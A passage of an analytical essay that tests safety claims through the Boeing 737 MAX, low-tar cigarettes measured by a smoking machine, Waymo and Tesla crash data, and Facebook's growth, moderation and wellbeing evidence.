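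Boeing gave the MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Late in development, Boeing made the software more powerful. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of this change, and they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

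On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding crews how to respond to the symptoms, but it did not mention the software, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its life. Boeing was still working on the fix on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so two days later.

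The harm from the MAX crashes was highly visible, and investigators soon suspected the right cause. Independent checking had failed before the first crash because the people reviewing the design depended on Boeing for the facts. The FAA could have grounded the fleet between the crashes but did not. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months and required Boeing to redesign the software to compare two sensors. Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification in 2020.

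A similar failure to act preceded the January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people. The safety board then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024, including 85 very close encounters. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

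### Whether growth caused the improvement

Growth cannot have been the main cause of the improvement in American nuclear power. The reaction to Three Mile Island kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades, and the figures improved at plants that were mostly already built or planned. Those plants ran for more hours each year, but partly because they broke down less. The number of plants may also matter less than how similar they are. Taylor and Wolak cite research that found France, with standard designs and a single owner for many plants, learned to run its reactors efficiently much sooner than the United States, where different utilities had bought different designs. That research measured output, not safety, but a lesson about a faulty valve is similarly more useful to plants that have the same valve.

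Growth probably helped aviation more than nuclear power. More flights expose rare faults sooner, and a directive that follows one accident protects every later flight of that aircraft type. Growing sales also paid for better aircraft. But Boeing and the airlines needed to make flying safer before most people would buy tickets, so some of the growth resulted from better safety. No study cited here separates the effect of growth on safety from the effect of safety on growth.

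## Low-tar cigarettes and driverless cars: replacing something more dangerous

The replacement argument depends first on whether the new product is less dangerous than the old one. Low-tar cigarettes appeared to be less dangerous because a machine had measured less tar in their smoke. The best evidence for driverless cars comes from data on injuries on city streets.

### Cigarettes for worried smokers

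In the early 1950s, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and caused tumours in mice by painting them with tobacco tar. Manufacturers responded with filters. Viceroy's advertisements promised "Double-Barreled Health Protection", and in 1958 Philip Morris launched a Parliament filter at New York's Plaza Hotel with bubbling test tubes and staff in white laboratory coats. *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), a US National Cancer Institute review that drew on the companies' internal documents, reports that consultants then warned that open health claims reminded customers of cancer. The companies began to imply safety instead, later with names such as "Light" and "Ultra Light".

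Public health officials also supported low-tar cigarettes in the 1960s. Many smokers could not quit, and it was reasonable to expect that less tar would cause fewer cancers among them. By 2005, "light" and "low-tar" brands made up 83.5% of American cigarette sales, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

### What the smoking machine measured

The FTC's test used a machine that took one puff a minute and stopped at a fixed distance from the end of the cigarette. Each puff lasted two seconds and drew in 35 millilitres of smoke. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, to compare the cigarettes of the day. On this test, the sales-weighted average tar yield of American cigarettes fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997.

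Several design changes lowered the machine's reading more than the smoker's dose. Makers put small holes in the paper around the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The holes stayed open on the machine, but smokers could easily cover them with their lips and fingers. A longer paper wrap around the filter made the machine stop sooner, although a person could still smoke the tobacco underneath. Some brands that yielded only 0.1 milligrams of nicotine on the machine contained 8.7 to 11.2 milligrams, about as much as the average American cigarette.

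Smokers who switched to low-tar cigarettes still wanted their usual nicotine, so they took bigger or more frequent puffs, inhaled more deeply, blocked the filter's ventilation holes or smoked more cigarettes. Since the ratio of tar to nicotine in smoke is fairly constant, they got their usual tar as well. Blood tests showed little or no relation between a brand's official nicotine yield and how much nicotine its smokers absorbed. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who switched of their own accord appeared to compensate completely.

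### Why early studies found a benefit

Studies in the late 1960s and 1970s nevertheless found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands. Later researchers found the same in several populations, so the result was not a fluke. One possible explanation is a selection effect. Low-tar smokers worried more about their health, and some may have quit or cut down after a study had recorded their brand. Researchers would then have attributed the benefit of smoking less to the cigarette.

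Adjusting for the number of cigarettes smoked could also mislead. Suppose a man goes from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 light ones and his risk stays the same. A researcher who compares him with people smoking 25 regular cigarettes a day will attribute his lower risk to the light cigarettes. In one large American Cancer Society study, people who switched to low-yield brands did smoke more cigarettes after switching.

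The society ran two such studies more than 20 years apart. Participants in the second smoked brands with far lower machine readings, yet smoking carried a higher risk of lung cancer than in the first, even after adjustment for how much and how long people had smoked. Comparing two generations is weaker evidence than an experiment, since more than the cigarettes may have changed. But national death rates showed no sign of a benefit either. The review concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not improved public health. It did not settle how people who had only ever smoked low-yield brands would fare, and it placed the burden of proof on anyone claiming reduced harm.

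### What the companies knew

Tobacco companies had recognised by 1961 that smokers would try to keep up their nicotine intake. In 1975, internal tests on real smokers found that light and regular cigarettes delivered the same amounts of tar and nicotine.

In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major American cigarette companies had broken federal racketeering law. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009. *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2012), a later opinion by Kessler, restates her findings that the companies knew smokers compensated for the lower nicotine in light cigarettes, knew these cigarettes offered no clear health benefit, and concealed both facts. It also restates her finding that they made misleading statements about low-tar brands to "reassure smokers and dissuade them from quitting".

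Kessler accepted only part of the government's case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she found no proof that the companies had chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. But their files described promising changes, such as filters that removed particular poisons and catalysts that reduced cancer-causing chemicals. The National Cancer Institute points out that a company could hardly advertise a safer cigarette while denying that its current ones caused disease. That denial may have deprived smokers of a product that really was less harmful.

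### How many buyers would otherwise have quit

For a smoker who would otherwise have quit, light cigarettes should be compared with no cigarettes at all. If light cigarettes had been 20% less harmful, and people who quit suffered no further harm, then total harm among 100 people who switched would have fallen only if fewer than 20 of them would otherwise have quit. If smokers compensated fully, light cigarettes were no less harmful, so even one person switching instead of quitting increased total harm.

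Many buyers were at least thinking of quitting. In a 1987 US national survey, 44% of smokers said they had at some time switched to a low-tar brand to reduce their risk, and 38% of those who had switched to light cigarettes saw it as a step towards quitting. A 1986 survey found that people who had switched to reduce tar and nicotine were less likely to have quit than people who had not. Light cigarettes may have kept people smoking, or the people who switched may have been those who found it hardest to quit.

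A study of US Air Force trainees comes closer to a fair test, because all of them had to stop smoking during basic training. A year later, 12.5% of those who had earlier switched to light cigarettes to reduce their risk were still not smoking, compared with 11.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review argues that the switchers cared more about their health and should have been more likely to stay off cigarettes, so switching probably weakened their resolve. This inference is plausible but indirect, and no study in the review counts the people who would have quit if light cigarettes had not existed.

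The belief has lasted. *Brand switching and toxic chemicals in cigarette smoke* reports that 43% of 1,151 smokers in a national telephone sample had changed brand or style to reduce their health risk.

### The case for driverless cars

Driverless cars do not get drunk or tired, and their makers have often argued for them by citing the deaths that human drivers cause. In 2018 John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, predicted that such cars would prevent 1.25 million deaths a year, roughly the number of people then dying on the world's roads.

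Issues in Science and Technology's *Selling AI* (2019) criticises this figure for assuming that the cars would work everywhere, including on Indian roads without lane markings. Its main objection is that the promise of driverless cars draws attention away from measures that already work, such as the Safe System approach, in which engineers use roundabouts, central barriers and lower speeds to make drivers' mistakes less likely to kill anyone. Road deaths in Minnesota, an early adopter, fell by 40% in ten years. Among 53 countries, those using the approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines.

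The evidence for the Safe System approach has its own selection problem, since governments that adopt it may already take road safety more seriously than others. The essay also gives no example of a city that dropped a road improvement because it expected driverless cars. Waymo replies that it uses private money and that safer roads would help its cars too. This reply addresses competition for money but not for politicians' attention, which is harder to measure.

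### RAND on proof and delay

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked how many miles driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they were safe. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars were no worse. This is the rule of three applied to deaths. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and demonstrating a small improvement could take billions of miles.

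No developer had then logged much more than 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini notes that the calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Developers keep changing their software, so miles driven on earlier versions are weaker evidence about a new one.

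RAND's 2017 study compared releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that earlier release could prevent more harm. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had made the same point in 2016 when he asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?"

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region, and driverless cars that are 10% safer could take over half the driving now. They would save 50 lives a year, or 500 over ten years. If cars that are 90% safer will arrive in ten years whether or not the earlier ones are used, waiting for them would mean 500 more deaths.

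But the better cars would save 450 lives a year. If early crashes caused a backlash that kept all driverless cars off the road for 14 months just as the better ones were ready, the whole gain from early release would disappear. Early release could equally bring the better cars sooner, because developers would learn from experience, and that would strengthen the case for it.

The argument also assumes that the car is already safer than the drivers it replaces. It is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it does not justify selling a car whose safety is unknown. Since test driving cannot fully establish how safe a car is, the two RAND studies together support a limited release in which someone counts the injuries.

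### Waymo's injury record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares its total with the number that average local drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes in which | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
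|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| anyone was injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| an airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the rate for human drivers as exact, so they account for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison.

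People outside the car benefited too, with 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The human figures come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the rate for serious injuries in this way.

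An average driver in an average car is a fairly easy standard to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers and old vehicles. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a harder comparison, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study as finding that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. No comparable public data exists for sober drivers or for taxi drivers, whom Waymo replaces most directly.

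Waymo employees wrote much of this research, including three papers in a peer-reviewed journal, but anyone can download the mileage and the list of crashes and match each crash to the reports that NHTSA requires. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from every reporting company with the mix among human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data from Waymo. The results agree in direction with Waymo's, although a mix of crash types cannot show how often crashes happen.

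The record covers a limited kind of driving. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison includes no appreciable snow and does not adjust for time of day. Crash counts also leave out some failures. Yoshida, in *AV Industry’s Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire*, lists robotaxis that blocked traffic in Nashville, were swept away by a flood in San Antonio, or passed school buses that had their stop signs out.

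### Deaths and extra trips

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries because it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the 2024 national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would barely show that Waymo was no worse than average. The national rate is also only a rough guide to the death rate on city streets.

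A 95% fall in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely. Speeding and drunk driving are also leading causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars are designed not to speed and cannot be drunk. But a rare software fault could still kill more people per crash than human error does. Waymo used a computer simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like the smoking machine, a simulation measures performance under chosen conditions, so it is weaker evidence than injuries on the road.

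When Waymo was driving 4 million miles a week, it calculated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. This estimate of total benefit assumes that every Waymo mile replaces a mile driven by an average local driver, but some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

The assumption matters less for Waymo than for a product with a smaller advantage. Under the displacement test, total injury crashes fall if more than about 18% of Waymo's miles replace average human driving, and serious crashes fall if more than about 5% do. Those shares double if the drivers it replaces are twice as safe as average. Waymo says that it could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total traffic by more than 80%. This is the wrong test because the limit depends on how much human driving Waymo replaces. If all its trips were new, any increase in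 traffic would add injuries. If it replaced every human driver, traffic could grow more than fivefold before injuries returned to their old level.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. According to Tesla's 2026 figures, reported by the electric-car news site Electrek, there is one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. By those figures, driving with the system on would be about eight times safer.

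In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman examined an earlier version of these claims and called it "marketing puffery". He pointed out that the average American car in the comparison is more than 12 years old. But judging by Swiss Re's percentages, recent cars have only about a fifth fewer injury claims than the general population, so age alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. A bigger problem is that drivers decide when to switch the system on, and may do so on easier roads. The Next Web adds that Tesla reports the figure itself, using a different method from NHTSA's.

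Tesla acknowledges that differences in data collection may skew the national average, but calls the improvement "clear and undeniable". It considers a comparison with manually driven Teslas more direct, and this does remove most of the difference between cars. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which presents evidence for regulatory exemptions, reports 99% fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This comparison is better matched but narrow, and it still measures a person and a computer together, so the system's record improves when the person prevents a crash.

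A driver who trusts the system may also pay less attention, much as smokers changed how they inhaled. The European Transport Safety Council has urged governments to be cautious for this reason. Tesla's supervised record therefore cannot show how safe its cars would be with nobody watching. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had suggested that safe unsupervised driving would require 6 billion miles of driving data. In January 2026 he raised the figure to about 10 billion, but a mileage target does not specify how safe the cars must be.

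### Why Waymo's evidence is stronger

The FTC's machine measured smoke under fixed conditions, so its readings missed the effects of anything smokers did differently from the machine. Waymo counts injuries in ordinary traffic, so its total includes any injuries that occur because pedestrians step out more boldly in front of a driverless car or other drivers run into it when it brakes.

The car studies also compare more closely matched groups. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same districts, while the early cigarette studies compared smokers who differed in how much they worried about their health. Crash injuries are also usually apparent the same day, whereas lung cancer takes decades to develop. By the time the death rates were clear, most American smokers had already switched to filters.

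Compulsory reporting also makes it harder for a company to leave out bad results. Operators of driverless cars must tell NHTSA about every crash with an alleged injury, and the regulator can investigate gaps. But the law does not require them to report how far their cars drive. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurance industry research institute IIHS, notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates, so Waymo's results are not evidence that those companies' cars are safe.

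## Social media: more connection as a public good

Police and insurers count car crashes independently of Waymo, but nobody keeps a similar count of social media's effects on people. Facebook could therefore say for years that connecting more people was good for everyone, with little risk of being contradicted.

Before Facebook first sold shares to the public, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to investors that sharing leads to "a better understanding of the lives and perspectives of others" (Zuckerberg, 2012, *Facebook IPO*). Users had already made more than 100 billion connections, and he wanted to speed this up. He also praised learning from quick, small releases and repeated the company slogan "Move fast and break things", but did not mention safety anywhere in the letter.

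### Connection, speech and safety

The claim about safety came five years later, in an open letter called "Building Global Community", which *Here's the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg's Manifesto* (Ingram, 2017) reprinted. Zuckerberg argued that Facebook's users were unusually well placed to prevent harm because they communicated so much, because the company could reach them quickly in an emergency, and because so many people are good. All three reasons depend on size, so this is a true adoption claim. His main evidence was Safety Check, a feature that lets people in a disaster tell their friends they are safe. Facebook had activated it almost 500 times in two years and sent more than a billion notifications. These notifications reassured many people, but Zuckerberg did not estimate how many injuries the feature prevented.

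A separate claim was that more speech corrects false speech. In the 2017 letter, Zuckerberg promised that Facebook would focus less on banning misinformation and more on showing people other perspectives and fact-checkers' objections. Facebook's *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019), the text of a speech at Georgetown University, goes further, arguing that "people should decide what is credible, not tech companies". Zuckerberg had conceded in 2017, however, that giving everyone a voice might fragment people's shared sense of reality. At Georgetown he added that among billions of users, even a very small percentage can do "a lot of harm", which means that total harm can be large even when the harm rate is low.

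Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, had written about growth more bluntly in a June 2016 internal memo, which Bronner reproduces in full in *Read the Controversial 2016 Facebook Memo*. Bosworth accepted that connecting people might lead to a death through bullying or help terrorists coordinate an attack, but still called anything that connects more people good. He thought growth was "perhaps the only area where the metrics do tell the true story".

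After the memo leaked in March 2018, Bosworth said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*). Zuckerberg said that he and most of the staff had strongly disagreed with it. Because the memo was meant to provoke colleagues, it is poor evidence of company policy. It is also not a safety claim, since Bosworth granted that people might die. But it states an assumption that is only implicit in the 2012 letter, that a rising number of connections means people are better off.

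### More users to report abuse

In 2017, Facebook relied mostly on user reports to find posts to review. More users would therefore mean more people watching for abuse, but also more posts to check.

In March 2019 a gunman broadcast part of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook Live. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched during the 17-minute broadcast and that none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Some of those viewers had probably followed a link from an extremist forum and so were not typical users. But over the next 24 hours, Facebook removed or blocked about 1.5 million copies that other people had tried to share.

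Most users do not report ordinary abuse either. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, emailed Zuckerberg figures for Instagram in October 2021. In a survey, 51% of users said they had had a bad or harmful experience there in the past week. About 1% of those users reported it, and 2% of the reports led to a removal. Among 10,000 users, that means 5,100 with bad experiences, 51 reports and one removal. Many of the posts probably broke no rule, so removal was not always the right response, but the company could learn of only a small fraction of bad experiences from reports.

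Automated detection later did much of this work. Zuckerberg said at Georgetown that, of the terrorist content Facebook took down, its systems found 99% before anyone saw it. That percentage excludes whatever Facebook didn't take down. If users post 1,000 pieces of such content and Facebook removes 100, 99 of which its systems found first, the figure is 99% even though 900 remain.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, released thousands of the company's internal documents in 2021. In one, staff estimated that Facebook acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. The company replied that it also shows doubtful posts to fewer people, and that a better measure is prevalence, the share of all views that are of hate speech. Facebook put prevalence at about 0.05% and falling. This is a reasonable harm rate if one accepts the company's definition of hate speech. At a hypothetical 10 billion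 views a day, it would still mean 5 million daily views of hate speech.

### More revenue to pay for moderation

Zuckerberg also said at Georgetown that 35,000 people worked on security, and that the security budget exceeded Facebook's revenue at the time it went public. Revenue was $3.7 billion in 2011, the year before it went public, and $70.7 billion in 2019, so the budget was probably at least 5% of revenue. Growth made better moderation possible, because a small network could not have afforded this budget, and software that detects abuse costs little more to run when a network adds another million users.

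Wider use did not make Facebook spend the money where the danger was greatest. *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018) reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. By 2018 the country had about 18 million Facebook users, and United Nations investigators had concluded that the platform had been useful to people spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority. That November Facebook accepted that it had not done enough. According to the Haugen documents, the company still devoted 87% of its staff time for classifying misinformation to the United States in 2020, though North Americans made up only about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook objected that this figure left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries.

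Meta, formerly Facebook, had record revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and limited much of its automated enforcement to the most serious violations. Meta argued that it had been removing too much, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. That may be a good reason, but it means that moderation depends on what the company's leaders decide, even when there is plenty of money for it.

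### The 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's main feed would favour posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions" between people. He expected users to spend less time on the site as a result. Some research supported the change. Burke and Kraut (2016) followed 1,910 users for *The Relationship Between Facebook Use and Well-Being Depends on Communication Type and Tie Strength* and found that those who received more written messages from close friends reported improved wellbeing. Likes and posts addressed to everyone were not associated with improved wellbeing.

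Facebook then needed a numerical measure of "meaningful." Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, described the scoring system from internal documents. The software predicted how people would respond to each post and added up points for those responses, adjusting for how well the people knew each other.

| Response to a post | Points |
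|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Substantial comment or message | 30 |

The formula did not account for whether people enjoyed a conversation. Before the adjustments, a photo of a new baby with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post about immigration that started a quarrel of ten long comments would earn 300.

Facebook's own researchers soon found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had made their posts more negative to keep their audience. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Hagey and Horwitz also reported that staff had worried about a fall in comments and original posts during 2017, so the change may have served the business as well as users' wellbeing.

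The most informative evidence comes from later adjustments to single weights. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* that Facebook cut the value of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity did not fall. Facebook had already stopped rewarding predicted chains of reshares for posts about health and politics. According to an internal note from April 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this change to other subjects if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. By then, staff were treating the score for these interactions as the goal, although it was meant only as a proxy for people's wellbeing.

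Facebook replied that political division in America was much older than the 2018 change, and outside experiments give this reply some support. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment from the autumn of 2020 that randomly switched some consenting users to a chronological feed. These users saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, and after three months their political attitudes had not measurably changed. Because the experiment compared two feeds in 2020, it provides little evidence about the effects of the 2018 change, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether that change improved wellbeing.

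### Paying people to log off

Experiments on wellbeing have mostly tested reduced use, by paying people to stop using a platform. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited Facebook users and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The main comparison covered 1,661 people who would accept $102 or less. The researchers paid a random group of them $102 to stay off Facebook.

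The people who left gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less polarised on political issues. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. The researchers estimated that this was 25% to 40% of the benefit of typical psychological treatments such as group training or individual therapy.

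University researchers and Meta collaborated on a much larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election. The treatment group stayed off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and the control group for only the first of those weeks. Allcott and colleagues published the results for mood in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025).

| Experiment | Participants | Time away | Improvement (standard deviations) |
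|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,661 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks | 0.06 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks | 0.04 |

These benefits are small and may not be entirely real. Participants know whether they have left Facebook, and those who already think it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason. According to court filings made public in November 2025, Meta ran a test in 2020 in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project, and a spokesman later said the method was flawed because of participants' beliefs. The same objection applies to every experiment in the table. Ferguson (2024), in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health*, pooled 27 experiments of various kinds and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero.

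The public-good claim is mainly about what one person's use does for others, which even a perfect deactivation experiment would not measure. When one student leaves Facebook, her friends can still use it to organise parties without her. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) came closer by studying Facebook's college-by-college opening in the United States between 2004 and 2006. It compared the change in students' mental health after Facebook arrived at their college with the trend at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations across the whole student body, including students who never joined. Facebook had no ranked feed or smartphone app in 2005, so the size of the effect may be different now.

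Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students about this. The average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at the college leave together. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many students apparently stay because the others do. If that is right, each extra user makes the platform harder to leave and harms people who would rather nobody used it. This is close to the opposite of a smoke alarm's effect on the neighbours. However, college students are unusually dependent on a shared social life, and the same may not hold for grandparents who use Facebook to see photographs.

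### The dispute over teenagers

In 2011, 36% of American high-school girls said in the government's youth survey that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless. The figure rose to 57% in 2021, then fell slightly to 53% in 2023. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of this rise. The timing is consistent with his claim, similar trends appeared in several other English-speaking countries, and girls, who use social media more heavily, were worse affected than boys.

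Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replied in a review of the book in *Nature* that hundreds of studies had found no effect, small effects or mixed ones, and that unhappy teenagers may go online more because they are unhappy. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge objected that the analysis combined boys with girls and social media with television. They found a considerably stronger association when they analysed girls' social media use separately, though this does not show whether the social media use or the low wellbeing came first.

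A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. If Instagram lowered the wellbeing of one user in 50 by two standard deviations and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is what the Instagram experiment found. The experiment cannot distinguish that situation from a tiny effect on everyone, though its exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of the benefit of leaving.

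Instagram's internal research also pointed to a vulnerable group. In one set of slides, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that on 11 of 12 problems in the same research, such as loneliness, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Both figures rely on the girls' own explanations of their feelings, and they may not know the cause.

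The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. The National Academies concluded in a 2023 report that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. In the same year the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned that there was not yet enough evidence to call it sufficiently safe for children. Both statements can be true, but the two sides differ over what to do while the evidence is incomplete, as Kehoe and Henderson did over lead. I think settling the causal question would take a randomised trial on children, and very few researchers have run one.

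### Crowd-written notes, an outside board and accounts for teenagers

False claims often travel faster than true ones, which is a problem for the idea that speech corrects speech. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that people were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones. Twitter, now called X, responded with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025.

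A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp approve its own notes. X instead fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the model infers from past disagreements. If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for its high ratings. The remainder, i_n, is high only when people who usually disagree with each other find the note helpful. X normally publishes a note when i_n reaches about 0.4.

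Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, judged 97.5% of a sample of 205 published notes to be entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most sharing happens before the note arrives. Many notes never appear because the two camps must agree first. Speech can therefore correct false speech, but slowly, and here it needed a carefully designed rule for which notes to publish.

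The Oversight Board, which Zuckerberg promised at Georgetown, began taking cases in 2020. Meta pays for it through a trust and must obey its rulings on individual posts, but may reject its broader recommendations. In 2021 the board received more than a million appeals, decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14 of them (70%). Because the board chooses hard cases, that percentage is not Meta's general error rate.

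The board has publicly criticised its funder. In 2021 it said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment, and in 2025 it called Meta's January changes hasty. But it has no binding power over how Meta ranks posts, so it could not have reversed the 2018 change.

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which are private and limit messages by default, in September 2024. Béjar, academic researchers and several campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for the report *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). They judged 30 ineffective or no longer available, and found that only eight worked fully as described. Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers with these accounts saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. The testers were already critics of Meta, but others can repeat their tests. Meta's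 reply depends on data that only Meta holds.

### What the 2026 trials decided

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for young plaintiffs sued over design features such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds.

The first case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jurors considered each company's negligence a substantial factor in her harm. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the punitive damages was $2.1 million, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*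 (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

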